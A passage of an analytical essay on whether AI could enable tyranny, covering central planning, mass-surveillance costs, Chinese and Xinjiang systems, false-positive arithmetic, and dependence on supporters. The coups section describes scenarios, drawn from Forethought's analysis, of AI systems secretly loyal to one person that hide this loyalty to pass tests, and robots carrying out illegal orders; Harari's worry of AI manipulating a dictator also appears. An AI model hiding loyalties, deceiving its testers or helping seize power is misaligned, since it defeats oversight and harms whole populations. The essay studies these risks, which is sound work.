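λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten branches, α at 0.3 and a head office that can process five, λ must exceed about 2.7. If AI lets head office process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.4. But if managers can't pass on what they know, the result reverses, and they should own their branches, because only an owner gains enough from learning the neighbourhood's tastes.

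AI allows more local knowledge to reach a central authority. Detailed sales records can show a distant head office which ice cream a town prefers, something Hayek would have left to the shopkeeper. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a head-office computer to instruct stores when to mix dough and give out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

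These examples show that large firms can plan well, but unlike a planned society, a firm can rely on prices it doesn't set alone and on customers who can go elsewhere. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, doubts that their model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. He also points out that AI can move knowledge away from the centre. Head offices have unwritten skills in marketing and supply, and a café owner who could get those skills from a capable AI might no longer need a franchise. He is right that the technology itself favours neither centralization nor decentralization. But his case depends on AI spreading widely, and a government can restrict who uses it in a way that a café chain cannot.

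Central control could also stop people from producing the knowledge that it collects. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add to a common stock of knowledge whenever they work out their own problems. If an AI agent tells each of them what to do, they make less effort and the common stock shrinks. In the extreme case, useful general knowledge gradually disappears (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). This is a theoretical result, and nobody has observed such a collapse. But a planner could face this risk if its system copied what shopkeepers know and left them no reason to learn more.

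### What computing cannot fix alone

Shalizi's calculation assumes that the planners have accurate figures, and he writes that mathematics has no good way to deal with people who lie to them. Farrell and his co-authors made this their main reply to Harari. In their view, a government that trains AI on distorted records will get the same distortions back with an appearance of objectivity. For example, if police use arrest records to identify likely dissidents, the system will point them to the groups they already suspect. This happens in democracies too, but the people affected there can protest and go to court.

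Farrell describes a test of part of this argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang wanted to know how well AI trained on censored speech would recognise dangerous speech in a crisis, when people say things they normally keep to themselves. He scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The AI did badly because the posts reflected only what people dared to write. Much more censored data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy considerably.

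Yang's result comes from one task with simulated crises, but it suggests that a censoring government depends on freer societies for accurate information. One of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but leave Finland capitalist so that they will know what things should cost. A tyranny over the whole world would have no freer society to supply that information.

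Harari's supporters could reply that AI need not rely on what people say. Satellites can estimate a harvest without asking a village official, and payment records show what people buy. In 1959 such instruments could have exposed the inflated grain figures. They can give a government much of what it needs to know about physical things, but they reveal less about opinions. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Chinese citizens adapt to monitoring by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. Even where surveillance reaches those chats, people can keep quiet, and records of past behaviour don't reliably show what they would do if they thought others were about to act.

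An AI adviser might tell a ruler what his ministers are afraid to say, since it has no career or family to protect. But the engineers who decide what it learns and which answers to discourage do have careers to protect. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A ruler could order a franker model for his own use, but he would need to want bad news and believe it. Harari has since raised the opposite worry, warning in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI could gain control of a dictatorship by manipulating the dictator alone.

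None of this determines what a central authority should aim for. Shalizi points out that before a planner's computer can start, somebody must decide how many bed sheets are worth one lab coat. Governing a whole society requires the same kind of decision about how much freedom to give up for fewer infections, or how much grain to export while villages go hungry. Farmers and shoppers have views on such questions, but a system that only predicts their behaviour gives them no way to insist on those views.

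Rulers can also govern badly and still keep power. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information about what its subjects think, and it kept power through the famine. Ignorance has therefore limited what rulers could achieve more than their ability to rule. Poor information alone has never reliably protected people from tyrants, though a would-be tyrant may find it easier to win support if AI makes central government more competent.

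## AI monitoring of a whole population

A ruler who knows little about prices, harvests or public opinion can still stay in power if he learns in time who is organising against him. For that he needs information about individuals, which used to take many people to gather and read. Premise 4 is that AI can do this work instead. This is largely true of reading the information, but much less true of the work that follows once the software has identified a suspect.

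### From a message to an arrest

Suppose a woman writes to her cousin, "Come on Saturday and bring the others." For this message to lead to an arrest, a government has to collect it, link it to a named person, work out what it means, decide how suspicious it makes her look compared with everyone else, and act.

Collecting people's messages took little labour long before modern AI, because phone companies and websites stored them anyway. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) recalls that the US National Security Agency gathered more data than it could analyse in real time. The agency had spent billions of dollars, but when Congress wanted evidence that the programme worked, it could point only to a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group.

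Tying a message to a person is easy where the law makes people register phones in their own names. Identifying the owner of an anonymous account used to take an investigator, who might spend hours comparing clues about someone's job, home town and hobbies. In February 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a method that does this with language models. One model extracts the clues from an account's posts, a search finds people with similar profiles, and another model compares the best candidates. In its best result, the method identified 68 per cent of accounts, and nine out of ten of its matches were right. At that accuracy, the best older method identified almost none. The researchers had to test the method on accounts whose owners they already knew, including some people who had openly linked to their professional profiles, so a careful dissident would probably be harder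 to find.

AI has changed interpretation more than any other step in monitoring. This step used to be expensive because people had to do it. A keyword search for "protest" finds every message containing the word, including film reviews, but misses a message between two cousins about meeting on Saturday if it doesn't use the word. To tell whether the cousins meant a party or a demonstration, somebody had to read their earlier messages. A language model can read the whole exchange, including slang, and summarise what they are probably planning.

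Secret police used to rank suspects using card indexes, rumours and their own judgement. Before language models, computers could do some of this by adding up points for things like foreign phone calls. Language models let them also award points for what people write. Acting on the rankings still depends heavily on people, because software can block a suspect from buying a train ticket but officers have to question or detain them.

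### What the Stasi's reading would cost now

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one employee or informer for every 60. By common estimates, about 2,000 of the staff opened post, processing up to 90,000 letters a day.

People now write far more than that. If each of those 16.4 million people sent 100 messages a day with an average of 15 words, and an officer could read 250 words a minute, it would take 205,000 officers working eight hours every day to read them all. A language model can do the same reading for very little, as the following estimate shows. It rests on four assumptions:

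- Each person's 1,500 words a day come to about 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text.
- The model also reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the person.
- It writes 100 tokens a day about each person, enough for a score and a reason.
- The government pays typical list prices from early 2026, either for a small, cheap model or for a leading one.

| | Small model | Leading model |
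|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $0.10 | $5 |
| Price per million tokens written | $0.40 | $25 |
| Cost per person per year | $0.12 | $6.39 |
| Cost per year for 16.4 million people | $2 million | $105 million |

If each of the Stasi's full-time staff had cost $50,000 a year in today's money, the wage bill would have been about $4.6 billion, or $277 per inhabitant. Even the leading model would cost about a fortieth of that. Almost any state can therefore afford to have a machine read its citizens' messages, unless these assumptions are wrong by a very large factor.

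Listening costs more. Turning speech into text typically costs $0.003 a minute at commercial prices, so transcribing two hours of conversation a day would add about $130 per person per year. For the whole country, that would be roughly half the Stasi's wage bill. A government that ran its own software would pay less. Getting hold of the messages may be the hardest part when people use encryption that the phone company can't undo, and the estimate leaves out that cost.

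The comparison also makes the software look more capable than it is. Stasi staff also guarded prisons, spied abroad and arrested people, while informers could report what a colleague had said in a kitchen or sow distrust within a group of dissidents. On the other hand, people monitored by software have no treacherous friend to resent. Extensive monitoring also does not guarantee a government's survival, since the Stasi's enormous effort did not save the East German government in 1989.

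### Chinese cities and counties

China offers the best evidence on what governments do with this kind of information. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied. The dictator has to spend money on everyone, through clinics or farm support, to keep the mildly dissatisfied from joining the opposition. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less public spending.

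The test was the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Afterwards, counties in those prefectures spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than comparable counties elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. Counties that piloted a later network of street cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, almost doubling the average of 0.13.

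Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with the first system, and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in those with the cameras. Knowing who was dangerous seems to have reduced the government's need to please everyone else. A better-informed government will not necessarily look after people better.

Some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the system, but that cannot explain the arrests. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer held more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents or people may have learned to hide, but the data cannot show which.

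*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Simply comparing places that have it with places that don't would mislead, because places with more unrest buy more of it. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

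The researchers used the weather to test whether the police purchases worked. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, which the police cannot control, affect whether a protest also happens in a given place. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, the effect of favourable weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that differences in wealth or in how well places are run do not explain the result.

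The study also found that police forces hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some watchers and created work for others who dealt with its results.

In two of the four versions of the analysis, the one-quarter reduction narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The systems also predate today's language models, and the unrest was mostly small and local. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The evidence supports only the claim that facial recognition helps police contain local trouble.

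### The Xinjiang platform

The most intensive system on record operates in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app that officials use to access the platform. The researchers could not log in to the live system, but they learned from the code what officials were instructed to record and investigate.

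Officials enter details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of a car, and the system links them to a national identity number. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and alerts officials when someone uses an unusual amount of electricity, carries a phone registered to somebody else or leaves the area without permission. The app treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, as well as "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". Chen reports in *Human Rights Watch decodes surveillance app used to classify people* that the authorities are most interested in 36 "person types".

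Leaked government documents show how flags led to detention. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in part of southern Xinjiang during six days in June 2017. After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training" camps, criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. About two thirds of the people flagged were detained. ICIJ, a consortium of journalists, obtained the documents. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating Chinese government documents, told ICIJ that they were "very authentic". The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and has referred journalists to its own published papers about them.

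Another leaked file lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) describes the entry for a woman whom the platform flagged for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10 per cent of the detentions, and did not accuse any of these people of committing or plotting violence. About four fifths of that group were on the list because of what a relative had done.

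AI's role in this is easy to overstate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and targeting systems in different countries. Drawing on earlier investigations, it concludes that the Xinjiang platform used advanced computer vision to collect information but simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, to determine who was detained. A rule such as "flag anyone with a foreign caller" does not require AI. The camps grew because the government had decided to detain large numbers of people.

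The platform also created more work than officials could do well. One of them told Human Rights Watch that every area had arrest quotas, so the police began to take in drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who quarrelled, and called them extremists. Later the officials avoided marking people as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields and recorded that explanation if he agreed. The official said that everyone wanted to leave and nobody was doing the work properly.

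A language model could do some of these checks, such as comparing a villager's story with his phone records, and it would not get tired or feel guilty. It would have made the Xinjiang system harder to cheat. But it might not have made the system more accurate, because a more diligent check against the same rules would still have sent the woman with the sister abroad to a camp.

### Buying data and refusing contracts

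Democracies use many of the same tools. Sania and colleagues report that Flock Safety, a private American company, has cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities, and that 13 British police forces use vans with live facial recognition. Police who search Flock's records have to state a reason, but many give one too vague to check. Sania and colleagues conclude that such systems can enable authoritarian practices under any kind of government.

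The cases Sania and colleagues compare also differ in whether the monitoring was restrained. Amsterdam tested a system for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged more foreigners, and shut it down after a series of audits. Moscow introduced facial recognition in the metro as a way to pay fares, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain at least 141 people over protests. Some former protesters said the police had arrested them before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Sania and colleagues deliberately left the features that restrain such systems for later research, so their comparison cannot show that the type of government makes little difference.

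In the United States, the main dispute is about information that the government can buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But apps also collect locations and sell them to data brokers, and federal agencies have argued that they can buy this data without a warrant. In March 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau buys such data.

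Ball describes how an administration could combine these purchases with AI. Agents would match protesters' anonymous accounts to shopping records, AI personas would join their private chat groups, and facial recognition would be ready before anyone reached the street. This scenario is hypothetical. Ball claims that the necessary technology already exists, which is plausible because models can read text at low cost and match accounts well. He also thinks an administration could at least argue in court that existing laws allow this surveillance.

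The same gap in the law lay behind the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. By February 2026 the department was demanding the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, that it had no interest in doing it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

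On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defence Department the same day, and soon added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

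The department had a reasonable point about who should set limits in a democracy, since voters can't remove a company's managers. But its assurance that mass surveillance is illegal offers little protection if the law doesn't count analyzing purchased data as surveillance. A company's refusal also offers little protection, because reading messages doesn't require a leading model, and a government can download a capable open model whose maker can't control how it is used.

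### A million innocent suspects

Because organisers are rare, a system that monitors everyone can produce far more false flags than correct ones, however little it costs to read what people write. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 10,000 who are organising against the government, and a monitoring system flags 90 per cent of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of everybody else, it produces 9,000 correct flags and about 1 million false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If it flags only 0.01 per cent of everybody else, it produces about 10,000 false flags, and nearly half of all flags are correct.

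In general, if p is the share of organisers in the population, d the share of them that the system detects and f the share of innocent people it flags, then

share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate f has to be about as small as dp, which is 0.009 per cent here. The rarer the organisers are, the more accurate the system has to be. Errors can also build up if the system reassesses everyone each month. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and mistakes that fall on different people each time, it will flag more than 11 million innocent people within a year.

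A government cannot get from the first case to the second just by making the system stricter. Most such systems give each person a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people, but it also misses more organisers. The 40 per cent detection rate in the table below is hypothetical.

| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
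|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (90% detected, 1% false positives) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Same system, high threshold (40%, 0.01%) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 29% |
| Better system (90%, 0.01%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, but if it is high, real opponents remain free to organise. They argue that better engineering can't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

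They expect governments to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around politically sensitive dates, people protest, and the central government abruptly loosens them and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Since March 2022, China has also required large platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion to register details of those systems with officials and report changes. Major updates can trigger a security review.

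Their main example, the sudden end of zero-COVID, fits the pattern of tightening and loosening. But it is weak evidence about prediction, because infections prompted the district-wide lockdowns, not an algorithm that mistook residents for dissidents.

The dilemma also depends on how much a ruler minds punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the government apparently minded very little. According to official documents quoted by Human Rights Watch, people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and by credible estimates the camps held up to a million people, or about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. The government could accept so many errors partly because they fell on a small minority. Detaining the same share of China's whole population would mean locking up more than 100 million people, including relatives of soldiers, police and party officials, so the dilemma protects a majority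 much better than a minority.

### Checking the flags

AI could also review the flags it produces. If a leading model read 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, about each of the million people flagged in the first case, the review would cost about $250,000 at $5 per million tokens. If the model cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and kept 90 per cent of the organisers, 8,100 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people would remain. That is almost as good as the better system's result in the table.

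This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and the research on shared errors among language models suggests that this assumption may not hold. If the reviewer repeated half of the first system's mistakes, about 500,000 innocent people would remain on the list. A review that uses new evidence, such as location records or older messages, should do better than a second review of the same file.

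Even then, the system would have trouble learning from its errors. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment as fraudulent soon hears from the customer. But when police detain a man because he might organise a protest, nobody finds out whether he would have done so, and his denial sounds the same whether or not it is true.

Human reviewers do not reliably catch an AI system's errors. Sania and colleagues cite reporting on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to propose targets in Gaza and that reportedly had an error rate of about 10 per cent. The military said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to the reporting, analysts sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Reviewers under pressure to produce results tend to approve the machine's proposals, and a dictatorship can apply much more pressure.

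### Fear without accuracy

A ruler who mainly wants people to keep quiet may not need an accurate system. In the first case above, fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, but an organiser still has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 1 per cent for someone who stays out of politics. That difference gives anyone who knows about it a strong reason to stay out of politics.

A monitoring system might not have to work, because people who believe the government reads everything will censor themselves whether or not it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and urge democratic activists to challenge it by showing what the systems can't do. That advice has become riskier, because reading everyone's messages is now so cheap that a government could actually do it.

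Ruling by fear depends on leaving obedient people alone. Once the Xinjiang police were filling quotas with drunkards and quarrelling neighbours, keeping quiet gave people much less protection. A system with a 1 per cent false-positive rate avoids this problem, but people will fear it only if someone acts on its flags. In a country of 100 million, it would flag about a million innocent people. If two officers spent a day on each of them, the visits would take 2 million working days, or about 9,000 officers for a year. The country could find that many officers, provided they were willing to keep making the visits.

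## AI in place of the people a ruler depends on

The 9,000 officers in that example might refuse to go, some because they have relatives on the list, and if enough refused, the list would be useless. Rulers' need for willing people is the second of the old limits in premise 3. According to premise 4, AI loosens this limit by doing those people's work. So far AI has mainly replaced people who read and watch. It matters more whether AI can also replace those who make arrests, collect taxes and keep factories running, because refusals by such people have brought governments down.

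### How refusal limits a ruler

The political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from six sources: a recognised right to command; the number of people who obey and help; those people's skills; habits and beliefs that favour obedience; money and property; and the ability to punish. Each source depends on cooperation, even punishment, since somebody has to fire the gun or lock the cell. If workers stop work, officials ignore instructions and soldiers hold back for long enough, the ruler has no more power than an ordinary person.

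Something close to this happened in Germany in March 1920. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. A general strike then cut off the city's trains, water and power, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the streets.

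Refusal by a few people achieves much less. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. The government removed him and found other commanders, whose troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, in early June. Sharp accepts that refusal must be widespread and continue under punishment, and that a ruler usually keeps the loyalty of one part of the population and can use it against the rest. A persecuted minority may therefore have little to withhold, because the ruler gets his soldiers and taxes from the majority.

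According to Sharp, rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. On this view, totalitarian rule, the most intrusive kind, should also be the most vulnerable to people refusing to help. AI could change this by letting a government control more of people's lives without needing more helpers.

Sharp also argues that people can seldom refuse effectively as individuals. They need groups that can act independently of the state, such as unions, churches, villages and professional associations. Without such groups, a united minority can deal with its opponents one at a time.

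### The danger from insiders

Dictators have most reason to fear their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of those who served in that period lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders, such as ministers or army officers, removed 68 per cent of these. Popular uprisings removed 11 per cent, and another 10 per cent stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The rest were assassinated or removed by foreign intervention.

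These figures understate the importance of crowds, because insiders often act when protests have made a ruler look weak. Egypt's generals pushed out Hosni Mubarak in 2011 after 18 days of mass demonstrations. The figures also count the removal of rulers, not the end of systems of rule. Dependence on insiders has ended tyranny much less often than it has brought down individual tyrants, because many coups replace one dictator with another.

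Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in a 2003 book, explains how this dependence affects everyone else. The selectorate is everyone who could in principle help choose the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy it may include millions of voters, and in a military dictatorship a few hundred officers.

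Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping his coalition loyal. He can divide the money among its members or fund a health service worth $1,000 a year to each person in the country. Cash is the better choice if he needs 10,000 supporters, because each gets $100,000, but the health service is better if he needs 2 million, who would get only $500 each in cash. People outside the coalition therefore get a health service only when the coalition has more than a million members.

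The size of the selectorate matters too. A supporter who helps a rival into power can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival picks 10,000 members from a selectorate of 10 million and doesn't favour the defector over anyone else, the defector has a one in a thousand chance of being included. Supporters who are that easy to replace will stay loyal in return for small rewards.

AI could change both numbers in the ruler's favour. If software does the work of a ministry, he needs fewer officials, and those who remain know he could easily do without them. The danger for him is the transition, because a general who expects machines to replace his soldiers soon has a reason to move against him before that happens.

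Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the main threat to them comes from the masses and concentrate power when it comes from elites. If AI protected a ruler from both threats, the ruler would have little reason to make concessions.

### Three ways to do without supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The most detailed analysis is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning. The paper says that such AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of 2025, but could exist within 5 or 10 years. It identifies three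 developments that would make coups easier.

The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when they conflict. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. A human army would have included people who knew the order was wrong and had time to talk to one another.

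In a hidden-loyalty scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the army buys systems descended from it. The army's tests may come too late, since the systems could deliberately hide their loyalty to pass them. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears. But Forethought concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent model would involve too many people to go unnoticed. The scenario therefore depends on AI that can do nearly all the work of AI research, and on outside auditors falling well behind the company they audit.

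The third development is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, a company whose AI improves itself could pull ahead of the others, or a government could merge the developers into one project. Access could also narrow inside a company. Once AI does the research, few employees need the strongest model. A chief executive can still demand to use it without monitoring, arguing that this makes him more productive, and a president can make the same demand in the name of national security.

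### From advantage to seizure of power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI, and a fifth that gives an advantage to people attempting a conventional coup. The routes differ in what must happen first and in how many people the plotters would still need.

| Route | What must already exist | Human help still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to seize power | Armed forces with many autonomous weapons that put his orders above the law | Almost none |
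| An outsider activates a hidden loyalty in military AI | The same weapons, and tests that failed to find the loyalty | Almost none |
| Plotters hack military AI | The same weapons, and a large lead in hacking | A few people with access to the best AI |
| Plotters secretly build their own force | AI that can design weapons, and robots that can make them | Very little |
| A conventional coup, or the gradual removal of checks on a leader | A lead in strategy, persuasion or hacking, but no military AI | Soldiers, officials or voters |

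The first three routes do not require a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A country could therefore be at risk even when machines make up only a small part of its forces, if those machines are near the capital and controlled by one person.

The fourth route is harder today because the workers involved may reveal it. Suppose a secret arms programme needs 1,000 workers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 20 workers, the chance is 82 per cent. But automation removes only the witnesses inside the factories, which still need land, materials and electricity that would be visible to suppliers and in satellite images.

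The fifth route needs the least new technology. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI could let a president investigate every opponent for minor offences. It could also replace the officials who might leak or delay his orders. Electoral commissions are a particular worry because their job is to check the people in power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It notes that coups have since become less common, while concern has grown about elected leaders who dismantle checks from inside the system.

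Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not estimate it. Its scenarios show how a coup could succeed without human supporters, but each requires several things to go wrong together. The scenarios are most convincing when the machines are openly loyal to a head of state, because he already has legal authority over the army and would not have to deceive anyone to get machines that obey him. Scenarios with hidden loyalty are less convincing because they require a long deception that nobody detects.

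### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence over governments without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people's interests partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need workers to tax, and police and soldiers who come from the population they control. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

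Companies and governments would then replace people for ordinary reasons. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments fear falling behind their rivals if they keep human analysts. AI officials also cost less, don't take bribes and don't build up power bases of their own. Each replacement can look sensible and may improve services for years, but together they leave the state no longer needing its citizens.

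Schooling shows how AI might change a government's incentives. Suppose a government spends 100 on schools, which raises workers' output by 300. With taxes at 40 per cent, it collects an extra 120. If AI comes to do most of the work, and the same schooling raises output by only 50, the government collects only 20. It may still pay for the schools because voters want them, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

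Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would leave citizens dependent on the state. The state could stop the payments, and citizens who live on them would have no taxes to withhold in response. The researchers also expect citizens' economic and political losses to reinforce each other, as companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws on automation.

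Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families and ignore most other people. The evidence on whether this kind of income makes countries less democratic is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals generally did not, while Michael Ross and others find that oil has helped dictators survive since the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Qatar's rulers give its citizens free health care and little political power, and treat the migrants who do most of the work far worse. Not needing people's taxes seems to let a government neglect them without forcing it to.

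A state that depends on its people also doesn't always serve them well. Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach children to obey, though Kulveit and colleagues cite her research to support the idea that states built schools because they relied on their citizens. A state that needs its people may try to make them more useful or more obedient, and may treat them better only if that is easier.

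Gradual disempowerment also differs from tyranny as defined here, since it need not leave a person or small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that power might pass to AI systems that nobody directs. But if disempowerment does not go that far, it makes it easier for a tyrant to take power, because the workers and officials who could have stopped him would already have lost their leverage without anyone having to attack them.

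### Acting together

A thousand people who refuse orders on the same day are much harder to punish than ten thousand who refuse one at a time. Rulers can therefore weaken their opponents without changing anyone's mind, by keeping those opponents from acting together.

Chinese censorship seems to have worked this way. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, then kept checking which ones disappeared. Censors deleted about 13 per cent, mostly within a day. The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each, then compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

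When the event involved protest or seemed likely to bring people together, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Harsh criticism of the government and its leaders did not make deletion more likely. Some deleted posts had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying, and the censors removed posts about it. They also removed local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported but who had a record of organising people.

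The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of censorship, which censors also deleted heavily. The study does not cover what people were afraid to write, what filters blocked in advance or whom the police arrested. It describes 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and critics have faced greater danger since. In 2020 a court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer who had attacked Xi's handling of Covid, to 18 years in prison, officially for corruption. A government can let ordinary people complain and still imprison a prominent critic whom others might follow.

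King and colleagues report that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each for this work, and that there were also 20,000 to 50,000 internet police. They thought people did most of the deleting by hand, because no automatic method of the time could tell a post about a protest in the town of Zengcheng from one about its lychee harvest. Language models can now usually make that distinction, so a government could probably censor just as selectively with far fewer staff.

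AI could also let a ruler stop protests sooner, which may matter more. In Kuran's example of ten discontented people, nine end up protesting because each sees the one before. If the government hides or detains the second protester before the third hears of her, the other seven never join, and the police have to deal with two people instead of nine. A ruler who can stop protests this early needs fewer officers and does not have to depend on their willingness to fire on a crowd.

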